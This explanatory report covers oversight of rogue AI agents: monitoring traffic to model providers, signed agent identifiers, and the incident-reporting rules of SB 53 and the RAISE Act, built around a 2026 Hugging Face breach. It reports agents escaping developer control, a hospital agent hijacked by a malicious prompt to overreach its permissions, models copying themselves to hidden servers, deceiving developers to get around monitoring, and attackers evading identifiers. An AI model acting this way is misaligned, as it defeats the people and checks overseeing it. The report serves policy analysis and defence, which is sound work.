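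Bollinger and colleagues call traffic to model providers the most reliable place to detect rogue agents currently, because the most capable models run at a few cloud companies. Monitoring that traffic would cover an agent that calls a hosted model from a cheap server, but not one that runs an open-weight model on its own hardware.

It is also doubtful that an outsider could do much of this. Bollinger and colleagues write that no privileged access is necessary, but they rate the feasibility of monitoring this traffic as only medium, and that of spotting replication across servers as low unless regulators grant access to private data. The providers can see much more, so a search would probably need their cooperation or a law that compels it.

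### Identifiers for agents

Under the scheme that Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose, an agent would carry a lasting identifier, a description of what it is allowed to do, and a proof that a trusted registry issued both. They illustrate it with an invented hospital whose agent submits insurance claims:

1. The hospital registers the agent and receives a signed token. The token gives the agent's number, the hospital's name, the underlying model and the permitted task.
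2. The agent presents the token to an insurer, whose server checks it against the registry.
3. While submitting a claim, the agent also starts requesting the patient's old insurance records, which is outside its permitted task.
4. The insurer blocks the agent, contacts the hospital and warns other healthcare organizations about that number. The hospital discovers that a malicious prompt had hijacked its agent.

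Identifiers work well when an agent has an owner who registered it. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect that most agents running on attackers' own models will have no identifier. A defender could log unidentified traffic more closely or slow it down, but this helps only if most legitimate agents have identifiers, and several incompatible standards are competing to provide them. An agent that uses an ordinary browser may still be indistinguishable from a person, and a careful attacker could steal identifiers or keep changing them.

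To get adoption started, Mittelsteadt and colleagues want governments to require or subsidize identifiers in critical infrastructure, beginning with finance and healthcare. Both industries already have regulators and are likely to deal with many agents soon.

Identifiers could have helped trace some of the test agents of 2026. If OpenAI's filtered web gateway had signed every request that passed through it, a website that checked signatures could have traced the agents to OpenAI in May. The German wiki's old software would not have checked signatures, and requests from agents that left OpenAI's network by another route would not have been signed.

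### What starts the clock on an incident report

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the largest AI models to report "critical safety incidents". The table compares the two laws' reporting rules, using AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the California law, and the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026).

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
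|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours |
| The clock starts when the developer | discovers the incident | determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours from discovery | 24 hours from discovery |
| First public summary of reports | 2027 | 2028 |

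Both reporting deadlines run from when the developer learns of something it must report, so neither makes a developer find an agent sooner, and a developer that doesn't look has nothing to report. New York's wording is stricter in one respect, because a company that has the facts can't delay the deadline by putting off a formal conclusion.

The July attack illustrates the difference, assuming it had to be reported. OpenAI recognized its involvement on July 20. Counting from then, the deadline would have been July 23 in New York and August 4 in California, both after OpenAI's announcement on July 21. But OpenAI's on-call responders knew a good deal on June 27. If their knowledge had been enough to start the reporting period, New York's deadline would have been June 30, eleven days before the first data left Hugging Face, and California's would have been July 12, one day after it. The reporting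 rules don't specify whose knowledge within a company counts.

In fact, the attack probably didn't have to be reported at all. Mission Local reports that Jonathan Snow, of the California office that receives the reports, told a state hearing in August that it "did not meet the threshold". SB 53 recognizes four kinds of incident:

- someone accesses, changes or copies out a model's weights without authorization, and this causes death or injury
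- a catastrophic risk, defined as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, materializes and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

According to the Institute for Law & AI, the first three categories don't fit the Hugging Face breach, and it is far from clear that the fourth does. The RAISE Act, as set out in New York State Senate bill *S. 8828*, has the same four categories, so its shorter deadline would not have helped. A model that copied itself to outside servers and hid there without hurting anyone would be reportable only under the fourth category, if at all.

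Both laws also let members of the public report incidents. This is the only part of the reporting system that could alert the offices to an agent whose developer is unknown. However, the offices must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public. Reports are exempt from public records requests, and the yearly summaries are anonymized, so other potential victims may learn little from either.

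In August, OpenAI asked California to require developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and testing. This could speed up discovery, which a shorter reporting deadline would not, but only for agents that a known developer is running. The request was a change of position, since OpenAI had originally opposed SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

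A government can also ask for records directly. According to California's November lawsuit, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The state alleges that OpenAI then answered subpoenas mostly with public information and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has published a technical report, notified affected organizations and cooperated with the attorney general. If the figure is right, California learned it through an investigation that started after a public scandal, not through its reporting law.

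### Privacy, cost and surveillance

Most of these proposals involve collecting more data about people who have done nothing wrong. Identifiers could reveal which companies work together and how, and keeping detailed logs for later investigations may conflict with European privacy law, which requires organizations to limit the personal data they hold. Mittelsteadt and colleagues reply that cryptography can help. For example, a zero-knowledge proof could show that an agent is authorized to make payments without revealing who authorized it. Another technique would let a central exchange match reports of the same agent without learning which organizations filed them. They concede that such methods add complexity and are not yet widely used. They also want governments to loosen some legal limits on sharing data.

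Cost is a serious obstacle for small hospitals and utilities, which would need new software and logging systems to use identifiers. The paper proposes grants and tax credits. It also argues that attacks on these organizations cause harm beyond financial losses, citing a study that associated ransomware attacks on hospitals with a 34–38% rise in deaths among their patients.

The surveillance objection is harder to answer. Anyone who monitors traffic to model providers to find a few rogue agents will also record when ordinary people and businesses use AI. Bollinger and colleagues would rather build an international monitoring body that is independent of AI developers, relies largely on public sources and could start with philanthropic money. That would be much less intrusive, but they acknowledge that public sources alone aren't enough to detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence.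 To do that, the body would need private records from cloud and model companies, which would raise the privacy problem again.
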